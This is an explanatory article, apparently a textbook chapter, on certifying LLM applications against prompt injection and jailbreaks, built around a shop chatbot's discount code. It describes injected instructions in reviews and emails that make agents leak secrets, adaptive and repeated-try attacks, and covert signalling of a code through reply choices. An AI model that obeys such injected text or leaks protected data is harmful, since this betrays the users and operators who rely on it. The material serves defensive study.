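A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a property of the output holds for every input in a set. It has to use the network's weights because, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, a verifier that only runs the model and reads its outputs may need a separate run for every input. Verifiers therefore pass the whole set through the network at once, layer by layer.

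The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. The sum is $2x_1$, which stays between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4 because it treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ as if they could vary independently. This range is correct but too wide, and the excess can grow exponentially over many layers.

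A better method, CROWN, bounds each output by linear functions of the original inputs and finds the exact range in this example. When the bounds are too wide to settle a question, the verifier returns "unknown". *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) describes such methods as sound but incomplete, because they never certify a false claim but can fail to certify a true one. Splitting the input set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 GB to verify a network with a single hidden layer, whose weights take up only 4 GB.

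Transformers are harder to verify than older networks because attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, then passes the results through softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification algorithm for them and applied it to sentiment analysis. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes the area as underexplored.

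GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, appears to be the largest language model that anyone has verified from input to output. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, is about 65 times larger. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, took 50 prompts and let every number in the tokens' input vectors vary by up to 0.002. They approximated the whole network near each prompt by a linear function plus an error term, and checked whether the most likely next token could change. For 45 of the 50 prompts, none of the 20 leading candidates could overtake the most likely token. When they included the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this held for 20 prompts.

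The error term is a weak point because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from samples, though they doubled the result for safety. On a tiny four-layer model they also calculated a strict bound, which was at least 75 times larger than the sampled figure. The GPT-2 result therefore rests on an estimate and is not a complete proof, although their attacks found no counterexample.

Even a complete proof of this kind would be of little use to the shop. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, the permitted change is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region around a prompt contains no other message that a customer could type. The proof would also cover only a single next token, whereas a reply has many. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified only which token receives the most attention in the second layer. They succeeded in 41% of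 cases, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) certifies recurrent models such as Mamba on texts of unlimited length. Ordinary transformers do not carry a fixed-size state from token to token as these models do, so the result does not transfer to them.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without analysing the network. The defender starts with a safety detector, a model that labels messages harmful or harmless. A program makes many randomly altered copies of each message, runs the detector on all of them and averages the verdicts. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, write the averaged detector as

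$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}[f(z)]$$

where $f(z)$ is 1 if the detector labels the copy $z$ harmful and 0 otherwise. Because the defender chose the noise $p$, they can calculate how far an edit to $x$ can shift the mix of copies, whatever the detector makes of them.

Suppose the program masks each token with a probability of 0.9, and an attacker replaces $d$ tokens of a harmful message. With probability $0.9^d$, the program masks all the replaced tokens, and the detector receives the same copy as it would have without the attack. The attack can therefore lower $g$ by at most $1 - 0.9^d$. If $g$ was 0.95 before the attack, it is at least 0.54 after five replacements, and the majority verdict is still "harmful". Six replacements could lower it to 0.48, so the certificate covers at most five replacements.

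The certificate requires the detector to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens. If the program masked only half the tokens, a single replacement could lower $g$ to 0.45, and there would be no certificate.

Chen, Wei and colleagues used random replacements instead of masks to certify a GPT-4o detector against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For a Llama 3 8B detector, the average was 6.41 tokens when the attacker was confined to a padded region at the end of the prompt. A customer who writes the whole message can change more tokens than either average.

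Much larger numbers may be impossible because an accurate detector should change its verdict when added text makes a harmful request harmless. Chen, Wei and colleagues explain that 20 added tokens can do this, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger.

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence, applies the idea to the chatbot itself. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, gets a reply to each and goes with the majority. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on two known attack methods and found that their success declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters have changed.

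The new assumption is more realistic, but someone still has to show that it holds for each kind of attack. If random changes break an attack in 80% of copies, at least half of ten copies will be safe 99.4% of the time. If they break it in only 20% of copies, at least half will be safe just 3.3% of the time. A fluent request that survives a few typing errors is probably closer to the second case, where voting over several copies helps the attacker.

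Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, come closest to a certificate for a prompt template. In the notation used here, their program leaves the developer's text $s$ and $t$ intact and randomly removes tokens only from $u$. Suppose it keeps 5 of a customer's 50 tokens, and the attacker has changed 5 of the 50. The chance that a copy contains no changed token is

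$$\binom{45}{5} \Big/ \binom{50}{5} \approx 58\%$$

and a certificate can build on that figure. Since models cope badly with so many gaps, Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned theirs to reconstruct the meaning. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. Those are test results, however. The certificate itself covers only messages within a limited number of token changes of one that the system handles safely.

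### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, got a guarantee against longer additions from a simpler idea. Automated attacks often take a harmful request that a model would refuse and append a string of apparent nonsense that makes it comply. Erase-and-check looks for the original request underneath:

1. A safety filter checks the whole message.
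2. The program erases the last token and has the filter check what is left. It then does the same with the last two tokens erased, the last three, and so on up to $d$.
3. If the filter flags any of these versions, the program rejects the message.

Suppose the filter flags a request $P$ on its own, and an attacker finds an ending $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens that makes the filter accept $P + \alpha$. When the program erases exactly as many tokens as $\alpha$ contains, $P$ is left, and the filter flags it. The attacker gains nothing from knowing the defence, because the argument works for every possible $\alpha$. For a filter that flags requests with some probability, the theorem compares averages over a set or distribution $H$ of harmful requests:

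$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[\mathrm{EC}(P+\alpha)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}[h(P)] \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ with } |\alpha| \le d$$

Here $h$ is the filter's verdict and $\mathrm{EC}$ is the verdict of the whole procedure, with 1 meaning harmful. Running the filter on the plain requests, with no attack added, is enough to find the certified detection rate.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The last column gives this number for a received message of 50 tokens.

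| Permitted addition | Growth in checks | Checks for 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One block at the end, up to 20 tokens | $d$ | 21 |
| One block anywhere, up to 20 tokens | $nd$ | 811 |
| Scattered tokens, up to 6 | $n^d$ | about 18 million |

Kumar and colleagues certified detection of 92% of 520 AdvBench requests using Llama 2 as the filter. DistilBERT, a smaller model they trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test requests. Every extra check is another chance of a false alarm, so they also measured how many harmless messages each filter accepted. For endings of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 filter accepted 97% and the DistilBERT filter 98%.

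If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless messages and 811 checks would reject 56%. In practice the erased versions of a message resemble each other, so the errors are not independent. Kumar and colleagues also included erased versions of harmless messages in DistilBERT's training. DistilBERT still accepted 98.3% of harmless messages when the program checked for blocks of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the message, which took 0.3 seconds per message. Llama 2 lost accuracy faster, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens. Checking for six scattered tokens with DistilBERT took 28 seconds per message.

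Checking only a random 30% of the erased versions caught over 90% of the automated attacks generated for the test. This variant has no certificate, because it may skip the version in which exactly the adversarial text is erased.

The shop could run erase-and-check with a filter that flags requests for the discount code, and send a fixed refusal whenever it rejects a message. If the filter reliably flags "What is the discount code?", then $p(u) = 0$ for that question followed by any 20 tokens. This limited-input guarantee is rare in covering an astronomical number of messages. But it comes from the filter and the refusal, and would hold even if the template contained no security rule.

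The guarantee also covers only harmful requests that the filter detects when there is no attack. With Llama 2, the filter missed 8% of the AdvBench requests under those conditions, so the theorem does not apply to them. An attacker can also reword a request until the filter misses it, and erasing parts of the prompt may then not uncover anything the filter can detect. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check on fluent jailbreaks such as role-play scenarios and found the same attack success rate at all three erasure depths.

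Indirect injection reverses the roles, because the inserted text is dangerous and the text around it is harmless. If a 200-token product review hides a 15-token instruction, the program would have to erase the other 185 tokens to run the filter on the instruction alone. The certificate would apply only if the filter already recognised the instruction within a larger part of the review.

### Code that does not rely on the model

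An argument that doesn't depend on how the model behaves can cover every message. For example, the reply cut to nine characters cannot contain MAPLE-7731, which has ten. A runtime monitor extends this approach to tools. It is ordinary code outside the model that allows or denies each action the model requests, such as sending an email. A programmer can prove what the monitor does without knowing why the model made the request.

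*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) tries to build a similar barrier inside the model by assigning a trust level to each token and blocking attention between certain levels. Its theorem states that less trusted tokens cannot influence the internal states at more trusted ones. But the mask given in the paper stops less trusted tokens from attending to more trusted ones, which blocks influence in the opposite direction. In the shop's template, the theorem would hold without any mask, because a chat model processes text from left to right and its states in $s$ do not depend on the later text $u$. Injections still work because the model computes its reply after processing both $s$ and $u$.

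*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which fixes a plan of tool calls from the user's request before any outside text comes in. A separate model with no tools then answers questions about the outside text. An interpreter tags each value and checks the tags against a policy before every tool call. An instruction hidden in a product review can corrupt the separate model's answer, but it cannot add a step to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) notes that the case for CaMeL's security is an argument from its design, not a formal proof.

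### PlanTERS and relative security

Dongol's own framework, PlanTERS, provides proofs for agents (programs in which an LLM can use tools) that work from a fixed plan. It assumes the worst case, in which the attacker decides which outside text the model treats as an instruction, what call that instruction produces and when the model acts on it. The injected call can include anything in the agent's memory.

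The classical security property for such a system is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. This is too strict for many useful agents. If Alice's assistant answers meeting requests by sending her calendar, an attacker who asks for a meeting will see the calendar, which violates noninterference even though Alice wants the assistant to work this way.

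Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent. It has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never obeys outside text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker can tell two secrets apart only when some input would also have told them apart in the reference agent. Leaving out some bookkeeping about the agent's initial memory, the condition for every pair of secrets $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$ is

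$$\exists a:\; V(\sigma_1,a) \ne V(\sigma_2,a) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists a':\; V_{\text{ref}}(\sigma_1,a') \ne V_{\text{ref}}(\sigma_2,a')$$

where $V(\sigma, a)$ is what the attacker sees when the secret is $\sigma$ and the attacker's text is $a$. If an injected instruction makes Alice's assistant send her calendar, the agent still passes, because an ordinary meeting request would have had the same effect. If the instruction makes it send a password reset code, the agent fails, since no input makes the reference agent send that.

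The main theorem concerns a fence, which is a monitor rule that revokes tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of an email, and the agent has her account number in memory and a tool for fetching web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it, which would send the number to the address's owner. A fence prevents this because the monitor revokes the fetch tool before the model can follow the instruction.

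Dongol proves that the fence makes every plan relatively secure if it covers every tool that an injection can call and nothing later restores those tools. The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real model makes an injected call, the monitor denies it silently and the attacker sees nothing, so the reference agent can wait. At every other step, the two agents do the same thing. AI models helped write the development, which is about 31,600 lines long, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked all of it.

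The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so the secret cannot affect when it follows them. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing, and does not see refusals. For agents that run indefinitely, the model must also eventually stop following injections.

### The 25 test agents

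Dongol also judged 25 small agents, each isolating one mechanism. Ten came out secure, nine leaked, and the verdict on the other six depends on further assumptions, such as whether the attacker sees refusals. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example, not the mechanism in general.

Several failures come from the order of events. One agent reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, then locks the sending tool. An injected call can send out the secret before the tool is locked. Locking the tool just after the agent reads the email protects that secret, but anything already in the agent's memory can still leak. Only locking the tool before the agent reads the email prevents both leaks.

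A limit of one message per run has a similar problem. It stops the attacker only if the plan sends its own message before reading the email. If the plan reads the email first, the injected message can use up the limit and leak the reset code, and the user's own reply then fails.

Human approval works better when it covers the exact message. In one agent, Alice approves the next use of the sending tool, and the injection uses her approval to send private data. In another, she approves a particular text, and the monitor allows only that text. The second agent is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages. But if the private data matches the approved text, the injected call sends it slightly early, so an attacker who can measure timing learns that they match.

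In one agent based on CaMeL's tags, the monitor refuses to send any value tagged as private. This agent is secure however the second model behaves, as long as refusals stay hidden, but it also refuses to send the honest reply. In another agent, the plan sends the public value 1 or 0 depending on the second model's answer. Both values pass the tag check, but a corrupted answer can make which one is sent depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close this channel, but Dongol leaves that mode to future work.

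Spotlighting fails in this framework unless one adds an assumption about the model. Dongol represents the marking as any function that never turns two different texts into the same one. The attacker chooses how the model interprets text, so they can choose a model that undoes the marking and follows the instructions in the text. The agent therefore leaks for every possible marking. It becomes secure if the model ignores instructions in marked text, but a developer would need to prove that the model does this. The result shows that marking the text cannot by itself provide a proof of security. It doesn't estimate how often Spotlighting fails on a real model.

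### Where the PlanTERS proofs stop

The PlanTERS theorems cover only leaks, so an injection that makes the agent delete a file or cancel an order without revealing anything does not count as a failure under them. They exclude agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes along, such as a support assistant that decides when to look up an order or issue a refund, because a reference agent would then have no fixed plan to follow. They also exclude any agent with a tool whose answer depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

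Relative security can also accept a serious leak. Suppose the shop's assistant tells customers whether a code they type is valid. A customer could then distinguish any two possible codes by typing one of them, so an injection that prints MAPLE-7731 adds no new distinction and passes. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case, and the fence theorem holds for that version too.

The basic comparison also misses some leaks through the number of messages. An injection might fetch a permitted page if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden one if it is 1. A real attacker could see whether the fetch happened, but the definition compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between reads. A variant that tracks individual steps detects this leak.

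A deployed system must also meet the assumptions that every tool call goes through the monitor and that showing a reply to the user has no effect the attacker can see. If the chat window automatically loads images, for instance, an injected image address can carry a secret to the attacker's server without any tool call.

### What code can guarantee about the discount code

PlanTERS trusts the user's request, but in the shop's chat the customer may be the attacker. The shop would have to treat itself as the user and the customer's message as the first untrusted text. With the code in the prompt, a fence would have to revoke every tool whose effects the customer can see, including the one that sends replies, so the assistant would be secure but unable to answer. As Dongol notes, relative security does not detect this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same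 abilities.

The shop could instead let the model choose among ten prewritten replies, none of which contains the code. Then $O(y) = 0$ for every message. But a model under the attacker's control could use its choice of reply to signal one digit at a time, so four messages could reveal 7731. A filter that blocks the exact string has the same weakness, since the model can disguise the code.

The better solution is to take the code out of the prompt. The program stores MAPLE-7731 where the model cannot read it and gives the model one tool, which requests a discount on the current order. A runtime monitor looks up the order and applies the discount only if the shop's records show a manager's approval.

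The model's input is now the same whatever the code is, provided that tool results and chat history don't contain the code either. The model's replies therefore follow the same distribution for every possible code, so no customer message can extract information about it, whichever model is used. This property is called noninterference.

It is also a better property than the shop's original one. If a customer types MAPLE-7731 and the assistant repeats it on request, $O(y) = 1$ even though the assistant has disclosed nothing.

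This change makes the assistant somewhat less flexible. It can no longer read the code out to a member of staff, or help an honest customer whose manager forgot to record the approval. The change doesn't help with rules that concern only what the assistant says, such as not giving medical advice, because there is no secret to remove and no tool call to check.

Suppose the assistant can also read product reviews and send emails. If the code around the model revokes the email tool when the assistant reads its first review, an instruction hidden in a review can't make the assistant email a customer's address to an attacker. But the assistant also can't email a customer a summary of the reviews. The shop could restore that function by asking the customer to approve the exact text and recipient, which adds a step to each email.

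For actions that leak no information, a monitor can at least limit the damage. If the assistant may grant refunds on its own judgement, the monitor can cap them at £10 each and 20 a day. No set of messages can then cost the shop more than £200 a day in refunds, but an attacker could claim all 20 before an honest customer asks for one.

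## Why the same prompt can pass one test and fail the next

A shop that leaves the discount code in the prompt relies on the model not to reveal it, even with a monitor in place. Suppose the shop sends an attack message on Monday and gets a refusal, then sends the same message on Tuesday and gets the discount code, MAPLE-7731.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, separates several causes that people often conflate. The program may have drawn a different token at random. The server may have computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Or the system may have changed, because the program retrieved different product reviews or the provider updated the model. Fixing one of these causes does not remove the others.

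### Sampling and temperature

For every token $i$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a score $z_i$, known as a logit. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how much the differences between scores count:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of opening the reply. "Sorry" has a logit of 4 and leads to a refusal, while "Sure" has a logit of 0 and leads to a leak of the code. The probability of a leak is then $1/(1+e^{4/T})$, where $T$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1 this is 1.8%, or about one try in 56. It falls to 0.03% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 12% at 2. The formula is undefined at zero, where the software instead picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), so this message never causes a leak.

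A low temperature is not a defence, though. If an attacker rewords the message so that "Sure" has a logit of 5, the leak probability is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 100% under greedy decoding.

Many applications also cut off unlikely tokens. One way to do this is top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen $p$ (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Stochastic CHAOS*). With $p = 0.95$, the set in the first example contains only "Sorry", which has a probability of 98.2%, so the program never picks "Sure". A test result therefore applies only to the sampling settings the shop used in the test.

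The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The same seed and exactly the same probabilities always give the same reply, but on a shared server the probabilities often differ slightly between runs.

### Why temperature zero is often not repeatable

The same prompt can get different replies even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced these differences to the way computers add. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they may have to round a sum. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but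 $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab found that computing an LLM's reply normally involves no step that depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. The popular explanation that results vary because GPU cores may finish in a different order each time is therefore mostly wrong.

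The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, two processor units share the work and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, and with a hosted model the shop can neither see nor control that.

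The resulting errors are tiny and usually change nothing, but when two tokens are almost tied, the errors can decide which one ranks first. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

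Once two outputs from the same prompt differ by one token, the text that follows usually differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in batches of changing size. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After it, very few tokens matched before the next difference.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared token probabilities instead of the output text. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times per setting, in a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions. They compared runs only up to the first difference in the text, so that every probability referred to the same preceding text. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably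 from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. Bigger batches increased the variation, but the type of processor and the model made little difference. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with softmax, because the logits varied about equally everywhere. With two tokens at a temperature of 1, a small change $\delta$ in the difference between the logits changes the probability by about

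$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.1% only becomes about 0.11%. Rounding errors of this size matter when the model is nearly undecided between refusing and complying, but they can't turn a very rare leak into a common one. Models that reason at length before answering may be more exposed. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in such a model's early tokens can grow into different chains of thought, and the number and version of GPUs also affect the replies.

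In 2024, before Thinking Machines Lab published its explanation, Atil and colleagues repeated the same tasks on hosted models at supposedly deterministic settings. Every model's results varied, and the gap between the best and worst possible results across the runs reached 70% on some tasks, as Zhao and colleagues recount. Joshi and colleagues add that final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, were often much more stable than the wording. That helps the shop, whose oracle checks only for the code, whatever the wording.

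### Changes to the system between tests

Fixing the seed doesn't keep a web page or a database unchanged, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. If the assistant retrieves a new product review, the model gets a different input even though the customer typed the same message. The shop can rule this out in its tests by saving and replaying the full text sent to the model and the results of tool calls, but the reviews will keep changing in live use.

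Model updates are harder to control. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may release a new version under an existing model name without notice. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its replies to help developers detect such changes.

Rerunning an old list of attacks on an updated model can make the model seem more secure than it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each test, an agent doing an office task came across text with hidden malicious instructions. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for the upgraded model, and the best one succeeded 81%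 of the time on tasks they had not used while developing it.

### Refusals that flip

For the shop, variation matters only if it turns a refusal into a leak. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how often a model both refuses and answers the same harmful request. He sent 876 requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 combinations of seed and temperature.

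When Larsen varied only the seed, 5–12% of requests flipped at a temperature of 0 and 13–24% at a temperature of 1. But full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1 (3.0%), perhaps because the replies were less coherent.

The judge caused some of the flips. With Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero, 154 requests got exactly the same reply under all five seeds, but the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of them. The shop's substring match always gives identical replies the same result. The choice of labels also affects the flip rate. On average, 24.9% of requests flipped with three labels, but only 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and 11.4% if they count as refusals.

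Much of the instability came from requests on which the rule is vague. In an exploratory breakdown, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A rule never to reveal a particular code is clear, so the assistant may be more consistent than these averages suggest. But Larsen used plain requests with no attack added and no system prompt, so his figures don't measure any template defence.

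Larsen also asked how many replies a tester needs per request. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. He recommends at least three replies per request, and more at high temperatures. This makes sense for a benchmark of typical behaviour, but the majority verdict is the wrong measure of whether a prompt protects a secret. If a message leaks the secret in 10% of replies, the majority verdict is "refused", and three test replies will all be clean 73% of the time.

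### What an attacker gains from retrying

Let $q$ be the chance that one try succeeds. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a message has a probability of $q = 0.1\%$ of causing a leak each time it is sent, a tester who sends it once has a 99.9% chance of seeing no leak. Over 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

A worst-case guarantee would limit the overall risk of a leak without assuming that tries are independent. If each message has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of causing a leak, the chance of any leak in $n$ tries is at most $n\varepsilon$, even if the attacker learns from every reply. A shop that expects up to 10,000 tries and accepts a 1% overall risk therefore needs an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million. Limiting the number of messages per customer reduces $n$, unless the attacker can easily open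 more accounts.

The 63% figure can be far off when messages differ in their chance of success. Suppose one attack message in a thousand always leaks the code and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of getting the code. If the attacker picks a new message at random for every try, the chance is 63%.

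An attack that fails on one try can succeed on another. When CAISI tried attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single try to 80% for at least one success in 25 tries. If every attack had a 57% chance on every try, each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so some must have had a much lower chance than the average.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three automated jailbreak methods on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with up to 1,000 tries for each of 159 harmful requests. Between 72% and 100% of the requests got at least one harmful reply, depending on the attack, the model and the judge.

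They then tried to predict these results from only 100 tries per request. The simple method puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent tries, and it missed by 12 percentage points on average. If none of the first 100 tries succeeds, this method estimates the chance as zero, and it stays zero however many tries follow. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the share of requests that the attack breaks within $n$ tries, then for larger numbers of tries $N$

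$$1 - A_N \approx (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ comes from fitting the curve to the data. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and 80% of requests broken after 100 tries, the formula predicts 92% after 1,000. The average error of this method was 1.7 percentage points.

Testing each attack only once can also rank them in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse on the first try than a model trained to write adversarial endings. By the 15th try the random attack was ahead, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. For the same reason, comparing two templates on one try each might favour the one that leaks more often under repeated attack.

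Tests that repeat an attack need a control for the effect of repetition alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes one that sends the model each of 50 harmful requests 100 times in its original wording, at a temperature of 0.8. Repetition also adds nothing if every try gets the same reply. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a set of runs in which the recorded replies were copies of a single attempt, and recommends counting distinct replies.

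Real attackers also revise their messages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks each, starting with a fixed injection and allowing up to 64 attempts in all. The table compares the measured results for three of the agents with the predictions of the formula for independent tries, based on the first attempt.

| Model behind the agent | Tasks broken by the original injection | Prediction for 64 independent tries | Tasks broken within 64 adapted attempts |
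|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.4% |

The formula badly underestimates how often an adaptive attacker succeeds against GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2. It predicts too many successes against Sonnet 5, probably because every revision failed on many of its tasks. GPT-5.5 also looked safer than Sonnet 5 on the original injections but was more vulnerable once the attacker adapted, so the first attempt ranked the two models in the wrong order.

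The number of tries also varies widely between attackers. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to hijack an email assistant, teams that beat the text-classifier defences made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. If every submission had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 89.

Retries can remove almost all the benefit of a template defence. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that the outcomes of repeated tries were close to independent, though less so when the attacker resent the same message. A guardrail written into the prompt lowered the attacker's estimated success rate from 51% to 45% for one try, but only from 99.8% to 99.5% for ten. The single-try rates are uncertain by more than ten points either way, so the six-point drop may be due to chance.

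### Making the output repeatable

Servers can avoid batch effects by always adding numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs, known as kernels, to do this. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on this work to add a deterministic mode to their program for running LLMs on servers.

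The fixed order is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split up each sum. Gond and colleagues measured a 24–36% loss of throughput in SGLang's deterministic mode when every request used it. The loss can be larger in mixed traffic, because a single request that needs repeatable output slows the whole batch.

LLM-42 first generates tokens the fast way. It then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, which always add numbers in the same order. If a token differs, LLM-42 keeps the recomputed one, discards everything after it and continues from there. Users receive only tokens that have passed this check, and requests that don't need repeatable output skip it. Even when all requests needed repeatable output, LLM-42 had to recompute at most 11% of tokens, and under 3% in all but one of the eight workloads.

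CoRun, the system by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. This lets it keep most of the fast kernels, which give the same result as long as the batch size stays fixed.

| Measurement | Ordinary | Batch-invariant | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: time for 1,000 short replies | 26 s | 42–55 s | not tested |
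| Gond and colleagues: tokens per second for 11 requests, one of which needs repeatable output | 931 | 415 | 911 (LLM-42) |
| Zhao and colleagues: time for one generation step with 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 32.6 ms (CoRun) |

Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% for batch-invariant kernels. CoRun suits busy servers, but when it has only one request to process, most of its work goes into dummy entries and it can be slower than batch-invariant kernels. It would therefore be a poor choice for a small shop that runs its own model for a few customers at a time. A shop that uses a hosted model can use these methods only if the provider offers them.

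Repeatable output makes a leak much easier to fix. If the code appears in a test, the shop can change the template, replay the message with the same seed and check whether that leak is gone. Zhao and colleagues prove that CoRun gives the same reply to the same prompt and seed regardless of the other requests in the batch. The proof assumes the same model weights, sampling settings, hardware and software, so it no longer applies once the provider updates the model.

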